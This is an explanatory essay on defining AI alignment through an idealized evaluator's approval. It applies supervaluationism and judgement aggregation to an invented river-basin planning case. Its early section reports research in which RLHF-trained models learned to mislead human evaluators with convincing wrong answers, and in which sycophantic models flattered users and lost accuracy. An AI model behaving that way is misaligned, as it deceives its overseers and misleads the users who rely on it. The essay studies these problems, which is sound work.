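# Indeterminate approval of AI outputs: supervaluations, partial predicates and degrees

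## What is it for an idealized evaluator to approve an AI output, and how can the answer be missing?

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Its researchers need an account of what success would be, and one family of accounts appeals to human judgement. The judge is usually a hypothetical person, called an idealized evaluator, who is a real human imagined with better information, more time or clearer reasoning. An approval-based definition holds that an output (an answer, a plan, a piece of code) is aligned exactly if the idealized evaluator would approve it after examining it properly.

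A person can be improved in more than one way, however, and the improved versions may disagree about an output. A single improved version may also think it over and reach no verdict. In either case the definition may fail to classify the output, but somebody still has to decide whether to release it. Philosophers have written extensively about statements that seem to be neither true nor false, mostly those containing vague words such as "tall" and "heap", and their work offers several ways to handle such cases.

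### Why actual approval is a poor standard

Developers already use actual approval in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people rate or compare a model's outputs and the developer trains the model towards outputs that would score well. But raters make mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions with reliable reference answers, many of them about whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three, voting without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the questions. The researchers had chosen tasks that AI models also often get wrong, so this figure doesn't show how accurate raters are on ordinary outputs. Help from a model did not reliably improve accuracy. On questions that the model itself had answered wrongly, committees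 were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% of the time when they saw three candidate answers from that model. This comparison is observational, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

Training a model on evaluators' approval can also make the evaluators err more often. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared evaluators' error rates before and after such training. The rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming, because the model's wrong outputs had become more convincing.

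Flattery has a similar effect. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which 1,604 participants read or took part in conversations with an AI about personal conflicts. Participants whose AI endorsed their conduct became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated the AI's responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested its truthfulness while a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instruction, and 8.7% when told to agree with the user. Human participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, but they did not rate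 the flattering versions above the uninstructed one, so approval does not simply rise with the amount of flattery.

An output can also be too large for an evaluator to assess in full. Someone who signs off on a ten-thousand-page engineering plan, for example, has approved only a summary of it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) points out that checking the quality and safety of outputs gets harder as AI takes on harder tasks, and its own test case was only fact-checking.

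These are all defects in the judge or in the judge's circumstances, which is why writers on alignment reach for a better judge.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a design of this kind in December 2014, in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*. In it, a program called Arthur chooses actions based on the approval of a human called Hugh. For each available action a, Arthur estimates the rating R(a) that Hugh would give if he considered the action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating, E[R(a)]. In a more concrete version, R(a) is the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to judge the action.

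Arthur predicts what Hugh would say, and Hugh does not normally rate anything himself, so one Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can have a very long time to think, powerful computers, a staff of assistants and hindsight, all of which the real Hugh lacks. He can also review decisions that are far too small and numerous for a real person.

Hugh's approval depends on how he uses the rating scale as well as on what he knows. In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh mark down risky behaviour, or punish a collapse heavily and excessive caution only slightly.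 Suppose, for illustration, that Hugh gives 0.995 for turning back from a bridge that would have held. Turning back then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 0.995 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.99505, higher than the 0.99 for driving across, so Arthur turns back even though Hugh's knowledge hasn't changed.

*Abstract approval-direction*, a later essay by Christiano on Arbital, states the proposal more briefly. Each action a gets a score V(a), which measures how good its human operator would judge it "upon reflection", and the agent picks the action with the highest score. Christiano adds that nobody can define V formally without first defining "the operator" and "upon reflection". Both are hard to define. A long reflection may change the person who does it. Christiano worries that after enough thought he might care less about the real world, or become convinced that he lives in a simulation, so he prefers a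 few hours at a desk under normal conditions. But after only a few hours, Hugh may still rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and an agent that searches for high ratings may find exactly such actions. Christiano therefore proposes starting with a simple overseer and improving it in small steps, each with the help of the last, and he expects this process to converge on the right limit. The starting point matters little if the process does converge, but otherwise different sequences of sensible improvements end in different overseers.

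Christiano was describing a way to choose actions. An approval-based definition of alignment goes further and uses the same hypothetical judgement as the test of whether an output is aligned. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets a related standard for human oversight: it should be as good as if people understood all of the AI's reasons for an output and could reflect on them without limit. Reflecting "without limit" and reflecting for "a few hours" are different idealizations. The general idea is much older than AI. Under ideal-observer theories in moral philosophy, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of it.

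### Borderline cases and bivalence

A newborn is a child and a hundred-year-old is not, but competent speakers of English cannot say whether some people in their late teens are children, even when they know those people's ages to the day. More information about age would not help. These people are borderline cases of "child". On the usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* follows, a word is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases.

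Bivalence is the principle that every statement is either true or false. "She is a child" is true of someone on the first day of a long life and false on the last. If it is either true or false on every day between, there must be a day when she is a child and the next day she is not. Few people believe there is such a day, but some philosophers accept it and say we just don't know when it is. Others give up bivalence and allow a truth-value gap, so that on some days the statement is neither true nor false.

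### Five things that look alike

Someone who asks whether an idealized evaluator would approve an output, and gets no clear answer, may have run into any of five problems.

The answer may be missing only because nobody knows which definite verdict the evaluator would give. Some ignorance is always present, because the verdict is hypothetical and Arthur can only estimate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese, so she calculates his body mass index. A better method of inquiry may settle a question that the first method could not.

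A word is ambiguous when it has several meanings. "Child" can mean a young human or anybody's offspring, and a speaker can clear this up by saying which she meant. In discussions of alignment, "the user's intention" is also ambiguous. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), it may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. An evaluator judging whether a plan fits the intention needs to know which of these is meant, and the paper recommends specifying the target in advance so that nobody can reconstruct it from the results.

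Vagueness remains after that sort of clarification. Once "child" means "young human", no speaker can make it literally mean "under eighteen" just by intending it. Ambiguity and vagueness also differ in what a person may go on asserting. Someone who says that all bachelors are men can keep saying so after learning that "bachelor" is also a word for a male seal, but someone who says that a ferry is seaworthy loses her grounds for saying it when she learns that the ferry is a borderline case. The phrases that define idealized evaluators are vague in this way. For example, three hours of thought are "a few hours" and forty are not, but there is no exact number at which the phrase stops applying.

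Judges can disagree even when a question has a definite answer. If two engineers add up the same column and get different totals, at least one of them is wrong. If the definition names one judge, another judge's opinion is irrelevant. Disagreement causes trouble for an approval-based definition only when both judges fit the description of the idealized evaluator and nothing in the description favours one of them. Each is then an admissible evaluator. A case is a split when some admissible evaluators approve an output and others reject it.

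Vagueness can produce splits. Hugh after three hours and Hugh after five both fit "Hugh after a few hours", and they may rate the same plan differently. Christiano does not draw this consequence, which comes from applying the idea of a borderline case to his formula. Tools made for words with unclear boundaries, like "child", may therefore help here, because the vague description of the judge fits several specific judges, each with a definite opinion.

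Silence involves only one evaluator, who has the information and the time, considers the output, and neither approves nor rejects it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came close to describing this in a 1902 dictionary entry. He wrote that a proposition is vague when it is uncertain whether the speaker would have counted some possible situation as allowed or excluded, because the speaker's own habits of language were unsettled. Similarly, an evaluator is silent when their habits of approval are unsettled. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes a rough mechanical counterpart, a protocol in which two AI systems argue over a question. If the question is unstable, meaning that small errors in the intermediate steps could change the result, the protocol returns no answer, which is different from returning "no".

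### Three evaluators and a river basin

In an invented case, an AI drafts fifty-year plans for a river basin, covering dam releases, irrigation quotas, flood defences and compensation for flooded farms. The plans contain many thousands of interlocking decisions, and nobody can check one in full. The authority that commissioned them has adopted an approval-based definition, under which a plan is aligned if and only if the basin's water commissioner would approve it given better information, better reasoning and more reflection.

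The definition does not fix how much information, careful reasoning and reflection the commissioner should have. Evaluator E1 is the commissioner with the fullest data on the basin and a moderate amount of the other two. E2 is the commissioner with the most careful reasoning about how the parts of a plan interact. E3 is the commissioner after the longest reflection on what she wants for the people who live there. The definition gives no reason to prefer one of these readings to the others. The evaluators' verdicts follow, including one on option N, which is to withhold every plan.

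| Output | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | approves | approves | rejects |
| Plan B | rejects | rejects | approves |
| Plan C | approves | approves | approves |
| Plan D | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| N: withhold every plan | rejects | approves | rejects |

An evaluator can approve more than one option, as E2 does with A, C and N. Plans C and D look like easy cases, but the AI might not find a plan like C. Withholding every plan (option N) is not automatically acceptable, because it leaves the basin without a plan, which two of the three evaluators reject.

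Plan A is harder because the definition refers to what the improved commissioner would approve, but three improved commissioners fit it, and two approve the plan while the third rejects it. The difficulty isn't ignorance, since the table gives every verdict. All three evaluators give a verdict and understand "approve" in the same sense, and none has made a mistake the others could point out. By bivalence, the statement that plan A is aligned is either true or false, but these verdicts don't show which.

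## When is an output determinately approved?

Two evaluators approve plan A and one rejects it, and the definition gives no reason to side with any of them. One response, which philosophers call supervaluationism, is to rely on what all admissible evaluators agree on. An output then counts as aligned if every admissible evaluator approves it, and as not aligned if every one rejects it.

Let K be the set of admissible evaluators, and for each evaluator e in K let Y(e) be the set of outputs that e approves. An output is determinately approved if it is in every Y(e), determinately disapproved if it is in none, and indeterminate otherwise. This assumes that every evaluator reaches a verdict on every output, so that e disapproves any output not in Y(e). The scheme would have to be changed to cover evaluators that give no verdict on some outputs.

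In the river basin K is {E1, E2, E3}, and the table of verdicts gives these sets:

- Y(E1) = {A, C}
- Y(E2) = {A, C, N}
- Y(E3) = {B, C}

Only plan C is in all three sets and only plan D is in none, so C is determinately approved and D is determinately disapproved. A, B and N are indeterminate, even though A is in two of the three. Requiring unanimity needs its own defence, since subvaluationists, for instance, count a statement as true if it is true on even one precisification.

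Supervaluationism also covers compound statements, where it does more than a unanimous vote. Ordinary logic determines whether the whole statement is true or false on each evaluator's verdicts, taken separately. The statement is supertrue if it is true on every evaluator's verdicts and superfalse if it is false on all of them.

| Statement | On E1 | On E2 | On E3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is approved | true | true | false | indeterminate |
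| B is approved | false | false | true | indeterminate |
| N is approved | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| A or B is approved | true | true | true | supertrue |
| A and B are both approved | false | false | false | superfalse |
| A or N is approved | true | true | false | indeterminate |
| A and N are both approved | false | true | false | indeterminate |
| A is approved or A is not approved | true | true | true | supertrue |

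### Where the method comes from

Supervaluations began as a treatment of names that refer to nothing. Pegasus does not exist, so some philosophers hold that "Pegasus has a white hind leg" is neither true nor false. Van Fraassen (1966), in *Singular Terms, Truth-Value Gaps, and Free Logic*, asked what logic would look like if they were right. He filled each gap arbitrarily with "true" or "false" and calculated the truth values of compound sentences in the usual way. He called each complete assignment a classical valuation. A supervaluation assigns a truth value only where all the classical valuations agree. If b is a name without a bearer, "b is F" is true on some valuations and false on others, so it has no truth value, but "b is F or b is not F" is true on all of them and therefore true. Every tautology (a statement that stays true however its simple parts are filled in) is true for the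 same reason. But "if b is F, then something is F" is not a logical truth on his account, because b may have no bearer.

Fine applied the method to vague words in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). On his account, a vague sentence is true if and only if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise. Rosanna Keefe defended a version of this view in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), which Weatherson describes in his *Review of “Theories of Vagueness”* (2003) as the first book-length defence of supervaluationism. All of these works are about language. Treating each admissible evaluator as a precisification of "the improved commissioner" extends their method to another subject, and some of their arguments carry over better than others.

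Van Fraassen put no restriction on how a valuation fills the gaps in simple sentences, whereas Fine admits only precisifications that respect the meanings of the words and the relations between them. If every conceivable pattern of verdicts counted as an admissible evaluator, one of them would reject everything, so no plan would be determinately approved and "A or B is approved" would not be supertrue. The results in the table therefore depend on restricting the set K, and the restriction has to come from the definition of the evaluator.

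### Links between borderline cases

Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red that is also a borderline case of "small". It is indeterminate whether the blob is pink, whether it is red and whether it is small. But "the blob is pink and red" is false, because anyone who makes the colour words precise must count the blob as one or the other, and not both. "The blob is pink and small" is indeterminate, since a precise meaning for "small" can include or exclude the blob whichever colour it gets. Fine calls logical links between borderline cases, such as the one between "pink" and "red", penumbral connections.

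Plans A and B behave like pink and red in the table, and A and N behave like pink and small. So the statuses of a compound's parts don't always determine the status of the compound. "A is approved and A is approved" repeats an indeterminate statement, so it is indeterminate. "A is approved and B is approved" also joins two indeterminate statements, but it is superfalse. A rule that used only the statuses of the parts would have to give both compounds the same status. In logicians' terms, "and" is not truth-functional here. Fine used this argument against three-valued logics, and against any theory of degrees of truth that makes a conjunction of indefinite statements indefinite.

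In Fine's example, the link comes from the meanings of "pink" and "red". The link between A and B has a weaker basis, because it comes from how three particular evaluators happened to judge. If the authority discovers that a fourth evaluator, E4, is also admissible and rejects both plans, "A or B is approved" is no longer supertrue. The fact that the authority can carry out only one plan doesn't establish the link either, since one evaluator may approve several rival plans.

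Other links are more secure. Let plan A+ be plan A with one misprinted irrigation quota corrected, and suppose the correction is an improvement by any standard the commissioner could hold. An evaluator who approved A but not A+ would hardly count as reasoning well. "If A is approved, A+ is approved" therefore stays supertrue however many evaluators the authority adds, even if the approval of both plans is indeterminate. Roberts's *Supervaluationism Without Gaps* similarly requires admissible precisifications to include the clear cases, exclude the clear non-cases and respect clear comparisons between objects. Someone who relies on a supertrue compound about AI outputs should therefore check whether it would hold for any reasonable evaluator or only for the ones examined so far.

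### Excluded middle without bivalence

Excluded middle is the law that every statement of the form "P or not P" is true. "Plan A is approved or plan A is not approved" is true on every evaluator, because E1 and E2 make "plan A is approved" true and E3 makes "plan A is not approved" true. But neither half is true on every evaluator. Fine and Keefe identify truth with supertruth, which is truth on every evaluator. On their view, "plan A is approved" is neither true nor false, so bivalence fails even though excluded middle holds.

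Fine argues that "P or not P" can be true even when neither P nor its negation is. He says the objection that one of them must be true, leaving no gap, shifts between two meanings of "true". On any one precisification, a true disjunction has a true part, but there are no gaps either. Gaps appear only when "true" means true on all precisifications, and in that sense a disjunction can be true without having a true part. He compares this to ambiguity. If John has gone to the river to fish, "John went to the bank" is true if "bank" means the riverside and false if it means the place that keeps money. "John went to the bank or he did not" is true on both readings, although neither of its parts is.

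The comparison works only if "bank" keeps one meaning throughout the sentence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about supervaluations in general. Likewise, one evaluator must judge all the parts of a compound. If an authority sent plan A to E1 and plan B to E3, it would conclude that both plans are approved, and if it sent A to E3 and B to E1, it would conclude that neither is. Both conclusions are false on every evaluator. Dividing a large plan among several idealized judges carries the same risk.

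Fine argues that a sentence should count as true when it is true on all precisifications, because only this account, supertruth, meets a few reasonable conditions. Classical logic should apply once a language is completely precise. Making a language more precise should never overturn a truth or a falsehood. It should always be possible to make a partly precise language completely precise, and anything indeterminate should be able to become true or become false along the way. He thinks there would be no point in refusing to call a sentence true if it will come out true however people make the language precise.

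The condition about greater precision has a counterpart for evaluators. If the authority narrows its definition so that fewer evaluators are admissible, plan C is still determinately approved. If the authority widens the definition, C can lose that status, because a newly admitted evaluator may reject it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Tye with the objection that a statement which would be true on any disambiguation is not yet true. It would be true only if someone had disambiguated it, and in the river basin nobody has chosen E1, E2 or E3. The objection hardly affects plan C, because the authority knows that any choice would favour C and can act on that without deciding whether to call "C is approved" true. It matters more for "A or B is approved", because different evaluators favour different plans.

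Fine himself later proposed a different approach, in which vagueness concerns how a word applies across a range of cases and not just to a single case.

### Reasoning with "determinately"

So far "determinately" has only described results, but Fine also adds it to the language itself as an operator, D. For any statement p, Dp is true if p is true on every admissible precisification and false otherwise. Fine defines "it is indefinite whether p" as "not Dp and not D(not p)". In the river basin case, "determinately, A or B is approved" is true, while "A is determinately approved or B is determinately approved" is false. As long as the set of evaluators is fixed and exact, DDp is true exactly when Dp is.

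Once D is in the language, some familiar forms of reasoning stop working, including conditional proof. This is the rule that if q follows from p, then "if p then q" holds without any assumption. For example, if q follows from "plan A is approved", the rule lets us conclude "if plan A is approved, then q".

1. Suppose p is supertrue. Every evaluator then approves plan A, so Dp is supertrue as well, and Dp follows from p.
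2. By conditional proof, "if plan A is approved, then plan A is determinately approved" should hold without any assumption.
3. On E1, "plan A is approved" is true. "Plan A is determinately approved" is false, because E3 rejects the plan. The conditional is therefore false on E1, so it is not supertrue.

The problem arises from the meaning of "follows" in step 1, which Roberts explains using a distinction Timothy Williamson drew in 1994. An inference is globally valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever its premises are. It is locally valid if its conclusion is true on every precisification where its premises are true. The inference from p to Dp is globally valid but not locally valid, since E1 makes p true and Dp false. If supervaluationists used the local standard, conditional proof would be safe and their logic would be entirely classical. Williamson objected that they aren't entitled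 to use that standard, because a valid inference is supposed to preserve truth, and if truth is supertruth, preserving truth means being globally valid.

Contraposition also fails, and someone running a release process could easily rely on it by mistake. It would turn "from *approved*, infer *determinately approved*" into "from *not determinately approved*, infer *not approved*". Plan A is not determinately approved, but "plan A is not approved" is not supertrue, because E1 and E2 approve it. A system that recorded every plan without unanimous approval as rejected would put plan A in the same category as plan D. There may be good practical reasons to withhold both plans, but the evaluators have not rejected both.

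Roberts gives a similar counterexample to proof by cases. "Plan A is approved or it is not" is supertrue. From "plan A is approved" one can infer that it is determinately approved, and from "plan A is not approved" that it is determinately not approved. Proof by cases would then lead to the false conclusion that plan A is either determinately approved or determinately not approved.

Keefe responds by offering replacement rules that resemble the classical ones. Under her version of conditional proof, if r follows from p together with q, then "if determinately p, then r" follows from q. Applied to plan A, this yields only "if plan A is determinately approved, then plan A is determinately approved", which is harmless. She suggests that people accept the classical rule because they confuse it with this one. Weatherson objects that the new rules are too weak to be much use. They can't be used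 to prove even "if p then p", although that is supertrue, because they yield only "if determinately p, then p".

Delia Graff Fara showed that the classical rules can fail even without the operator "determinately" when people judge an argument against background facts, as Williamson (2018) explains in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*. In Fine's system, the valid inferences in a language without the operator are exactly the classical ones, but that result concerns validity that depends only on logical form. In the river basin example, anyone who takes the table of verdicts as background knows that "plan A is approved" is not supertrue. An argument from it to "plan D is approved" therefore can never lead from a supertrue premise to a conclusion that is not supertrue. Conditional proof would then give "if plan A is approved, plan D is approved", which is false on E1 and E2. So an authority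 that knows the verdicts when it reasons about its plans can't assume that conditional proof is safe just because nobody has used the word "determinately".

### An approved plan that nobody can name

Suppose a list contains only plans A and B, and "some plan on this list is approved" is supertrue, but neither "plan A is approved" nor "plan B is approved" is supertrue. Many critics of supervaluationism find this harder to accept than the failures of conditional proof. A true claim that something exists normally has a witness, a particular thing that makes it true, but this claim doesn't seem to have one.

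A longer series of plans shows how the missing witness arises and why supervaluationists accept it. The series has 101 plans, P0 to P100, which differ only in the share of a flooded farm's losses they pay. P0 pays 100%, P1 pays 99%, and so on down to P100, which pays nothing. E1 approves the plans up to P40, E2 those up to P55 and E3 those up to P30. So P0 to P30 are determinately approved, P31 to P55 are indeterminate, and P56 to P100 are determinately disapproved.

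The series of plans gives rise to a sorites paradox. If one percentage point never matters, then whenever a plan is approved, the next one is too, and since P0 is approved, P100 must be as well. Supervaluationists reject the premise that one point never matters, because each evaluator has a last approved plan. "Some plan is approved and the next one is not" is therefore supertrue, but the plan that makes it true is P40 for E1, P55 for E2 and P30 for E3, so no single step is determinately the one where approval stops. Fine calls this variation truth-value shift. He suspects that people are tempted to accept the premise partly because of this shift and partly because any particular cut-off looks arbitrary.

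Keefe replies that "there is such a plan" can be true without "it is this one" being true. She also cites Fine's and Jamie Tappenden's accounts of why people are unwilling to assert such statements even when they are true. Weatherson would have liked more on whether this reply works for predicates that describe how things appear to someone, and for those that may be impossible to make precise, such as "sort of nearby". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the "ontological honesty" of a speaker who says that there is a last day of childhood and then, when pressed, adds that of course there is no sharp threshold.

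In some ways, supervaluationism suits evaluators better than it suits ordinary words. Unlike the word "child", E1, E2 and E3 plainly have cut-offs in the example, so the supervaluationist can explain exactly why the existential statement is true without retracting anything. On the other hand, the river authority has to produce a plan, while a speaker who claims that there is a last day of childhood never has to identify the day.

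For that purpose Keefe's distinction is correct but incomplete, because the authority also needs to know which statement should trigger a release. For the list of A and B, "determinately, some plan on the list is approved" is true, but "some plan on the list is determinately approved" is false. A system instructed to release a plan whenever the list contains an approved one would therefore have to release something, even though it could not defend either plan to all three evaluators. The instruction has to require a plan that is determinately approved.

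Reasoning from existence claims requires the same care. Someone told that a list contains an approved plan might call that plan X and reason about it. Global validity allows the inference from "X is approved" to "X is determinately approved", and so to "some plan on the list is determinately approved". For A and B, that conclusion is false. Logicians call this way of reasoning existential elimination, and Williamson argues that under supervaluationism it can fail even without a special operator such as "determinately".

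Knowing that "A or B is approved" is supertrue is still useful, because the list will contain an acceptable plan whichever of the three evaluators the authority later chooses. A list of only B and N might not contain one, because E1 rejects both.

This also differs from a case in which an approved plan exists but nobody has found it yet. Philosophers who accept a hidden last day of childhood are called epistemicists. As Cobreros describes their position, they claim to know that there is a boundary without knowing where it is, so they believe in a witness they can't identify. Supervaluationists with truth-value gaps deny that the list of A and B has any witness, known or unknown.

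A related complaint is that it seems unprincipled for "or" to produce a truth from the indeterminate statements about A and B, but not from the equally indeterminate statements about A and N. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argued in 2016 that any adequate model of truth must be truth-functional. Donnelly (2025) replies in *Vagueness without truth functionality?* that the problem with standard versions of supervaluationism is that they lack enough structure to calculate a compound's truth value from its subject matter, not that they fail to be truth-functional. According to Donnelly, newer versions have this structure because they use conceptual spaces, a framework from cognitive science that represents concepts as regions in a space of measurable qualities. Colours, for example, have positions along dimensions such as hue and brightness. If the regions for "pink" and "red" don't overlap,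 the model itself explains why nothing can be both.

With three evaluators and five options, the full table of verdicts already does this job. But a phrase like "after a few hours of reflection" may admit infinitely many evaluators, too many to list in a table. Following Donnelly's idea, one could instead describe each plan by its position on dimensions such as compensation, flood risk and water use, and each evaluator by the region of plans she approves. One could then work out whether every admissible region contains at least one of A and B. This is easy in the compensation series, because each evaluator is a cut-off on one line. It would be much harder for real plans with thousands of interlocking decisions, where nobody knows in advance which dimensions the evaluators would care about.

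### Keeping the method and dropping the gaps

Roberts thinks supervaluationists caused several of these problems by identifying truth with supertruth. In his view, the method needs only the assumption that supertruth is enough for truth and superfalsity enough for falsity. This assumption solves the compensation series, because the premise that one step never matters is superfalse. The solution doesn't depend on the truth value of statements that are neither supertrue nor superfalse. Roberts calls the usual position gappy supervaluationism and his own resolute supervaluationism.

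Roberts argues that the gaps break a very plausible principle, that "S" is true if and only if S. On this principle, "plan A is approved" is true exactly if plan A is approved, and "plan A is not approved" is true exactly if it is not. By excluded middle, plan A either is approved or is not, so one of the two quoted statements is true. But on the view that there are gaps, neither is, so its supporters have to give up the principle for indeterminate statements. Roberts finds it worse that they don't apply their own method to the word "true". Every evaluator gives "plan A is approved" a truth value, yet supporters of the view deny that it has one.

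Roberts's own version also supervaluates "true". On E1, "plan A is approved" is true, so "it is true that plan A is approved" is also true. On E3 both are false. The principle therefore holds on every evaluator. So does bivalence, because each evaluator makes "plan A is approved" either true or false. Roberts also adopts local validity, which restores conditional proof, contraposition and proof by cases. But under local validity "determinately approved" no longer follows from "approved", so a release rule has to include the word "determinately".

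Williamson anticipated a view like this in 1994 and argued that it turns into epistemicism. A supporter would have to say that plan A is either aligned or not, and that there is a truth about which it is, but then refuse to say what that truth is. That sounds like describing something unknown. Roberts denies that his view turns into epistemicism.

The river basin table already contains every verdict, so if "plan A is aligned" has a truth value that the table does not show, something else must determine it, presumably a fact about which evaluator is the right one. But the definition was supposed to rule out such a fact. Roberts could answer that "it has a truth value" means only that each evaluator assigns it one. This removes the need for a hidden fact but gives the authority no new information about plan A. His version changes which inferences the authority may draw, but C is still the only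 output that every evaluator approves.

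## Why require every evaluator rather than most of them?

Two of the three evaluators approve plan A, which would be enough on many committees. Someone who finds supervaluationism too strict could propose that an output is aligned if most admissible evaluators approve it.

The trouble with this proposal is familiar from the theory of judgement aggregation, which studies ways of combining several people's opinions into one set. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, apply that theory to vague language. They treat each way of making the language precise as a "perspective" that labels every sentence true or false. An aggregation function is any rule that combines the perspectives' labels into one overall set, such as supervaluationism or majority rule. Their paper is about truth in general and does not discuss AI, so replacing perspectives with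 admissible evaluators is a further step. The theorems still hold after this change, because they don't depend on what the perspectives are, but whether their conditions are reasonable for approval is a separate question.

### How majority voting contradicts itself

Suppose an evaluator approves a plan exactly if she judges it both safe and fair, and the authority asks about a new plan, F.

| | F is safe | F is fair | F is safe and fair |
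|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | yes | yes | yes |
| E2 | yes | no | no |
| E3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the majority verdicts are inconsistent: F is safe, F is fair, and F is not both. Given the same opinions, an authority would release the plan if it voted on each criterion separately, but withhold it if it voted on the plan as a whole.

Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, mention it as a danger for developers who combine feedback from many people. It can also arise with numerical estimates. In an example from Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP. The median estimates of €106,000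 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averaging the estimates also produces a mismatch.

### Five conditions that only one rule meets

List and colleagues set out five conditions on an aggregation function. Applied to evaluators, they are as follows.

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result whatever the evaluators think, provided that each has a complete and consistent set of verdicts.
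- Consequence-closed truth: if the statements that the rule accepts entail another statement, the rule accepts that one as well.
- Global unanimity preservation: if the evaluators agree about every statement, their shared verdicts are the result.
- Sentence-wise independence: whether the rule accepts a statement depends only on which evaluators accept that statement, whatever they think about others.
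- Sensitivity: for each evaluator, there is some situation in which a change in her verdicts alone would change the result.

Their first theorem is that supervaluationism is the only aggregation function that meets all five conditions. This is surprising because the unanimity condition covers only the rare case in which the evaluators agree about everything, so it doesn't by itself prevent a rule from accepting a statement that some evaluators reject. Majority rule meets every condition except consequence closure, as plan F shows.

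The proof uses winning coalitions. A group of evaluators is a winning coalition for a statement if the rule accepts the statement whenever everyone in the group accepts it and everyone else rejects it. By independence, the winning coalitions for each statement determine the rule.

1. The statements are logically connected and the results must be closed under consequence, so a group that wins for one statement wins for all of them.
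2. By unanimity preservation, the group of all evaluators wins and the empty group does not.
3. Adding evaluators to a winning coalition produces another winning coalition.
4. If two groups win, their overlap wins. Suppose {E1, E2} and {E1, E3} both win. The rule must then accept "F is safe" and "F is fair", and so by closure "F is safe and fair". Only E1 accepts that last statement, so {E1} wins too.
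5. If there are finitely many evaluators, repeating step 4 leads to a smallest winning coalition, M, which every other winning coalition contains. By step 2, M is not empty. The rule accepts a statement exactly if everyone in M accepts it.
6. An evaluator outside M could never affect a result, which sensitivity forbids. So M contains every evaluator.

Logicians call a collection of groups with the properties in steps 2 to 4 a filter. The winning groups under majority rule don't form one. Any two of the three evaluators win, so by step 4 {E1}, the overlap of {E1, E2} and {E1, E3}, would have to win too. But {E1} and the winning pair {E2, E3} have no members in common, so the empty group would also have to win, and the rule would accept statements that everybody rejects.

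List and colleagues show that the theorem still holds with infinitely many evaluators. Sensitivity matters more in that case because the other four conditions would also allow a rule that accepts whatever all but finitely many evaluators accept, and no single evaluator could ever change that rule's results.

The authority will use its rule on plans that the AI has not drafted yet, so it can't tailor the rule to one table of verdicts. It is therefore fair to test the rule on verdicts that no idealized evaluator actually gives. List and colleagues also prove a version for a single fixed set of verdicts. This version replaces independence with a requirement that the rule treat two statements alike if they have the same supporters, and it adapts sensitivity similarly. Supervaluationism is again the only rule that meets all the conditions.

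The theorem needs a fairly rich set of statements, one that includes the negations and conjunctions of its members. Suppose a release process asks only whether a plan is safe, whether it is fair and whether it is both. It could answer yes when every evaluator says yes, and no otherwise. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) describes rules of this type as the only independent and consistent ones for such a set of questions, given some mild assumptions. Plan F would get three noes, which are consistent and leave no gap. But all three evaluators agree that F is safe or fair, so if the process also asked that question, it would have to answer yes even though it had already answered that F is not safe and not fair.

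### Raising the quota

A defender of majority rule might ask for a larger majority. How large it must be to avoid contradiction depends on how the statements are connected. A set of statements is minimally inconsistent if they can't all be true but dropping any one leaves a consistent set. "F is safe", "F is fair" and "F is not both safe and fair" form such a set. Let k be the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set among the statements. List and colleagues draw on a result from Dietrich and List's *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (2007) that a rule never produces a contradiction if it accepts a statement only when more than (k−1)/k of the evaluators accept it.

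For the questions about plan F, k is 3, so the share has to be greater than two thirds. Exactly two thirds is not enough, since each majority in the table is two out of three. Any larger share works because if more than two thirds of the evaluators accepted each of the three statements, fewer than a third would reject each one, and the rejections would be too few to cover every evaluator. At least one evaluator would then accept all three statements, which no consistent evaluator can do.

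The quota must be above two thirds, so seven of nine evaluators are enough, but a panel of three must be unanimous. Adding criteria also raises the quota. *When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List 2006) gives a four-person example that fits a third criterion, such as affordability. Each person rejects a different one of the statements "safe", "fair", "affordable" and "not all three", so three quarters accept each statement and the four results contradict one another. With ten criteria, k is 11 and the quota must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

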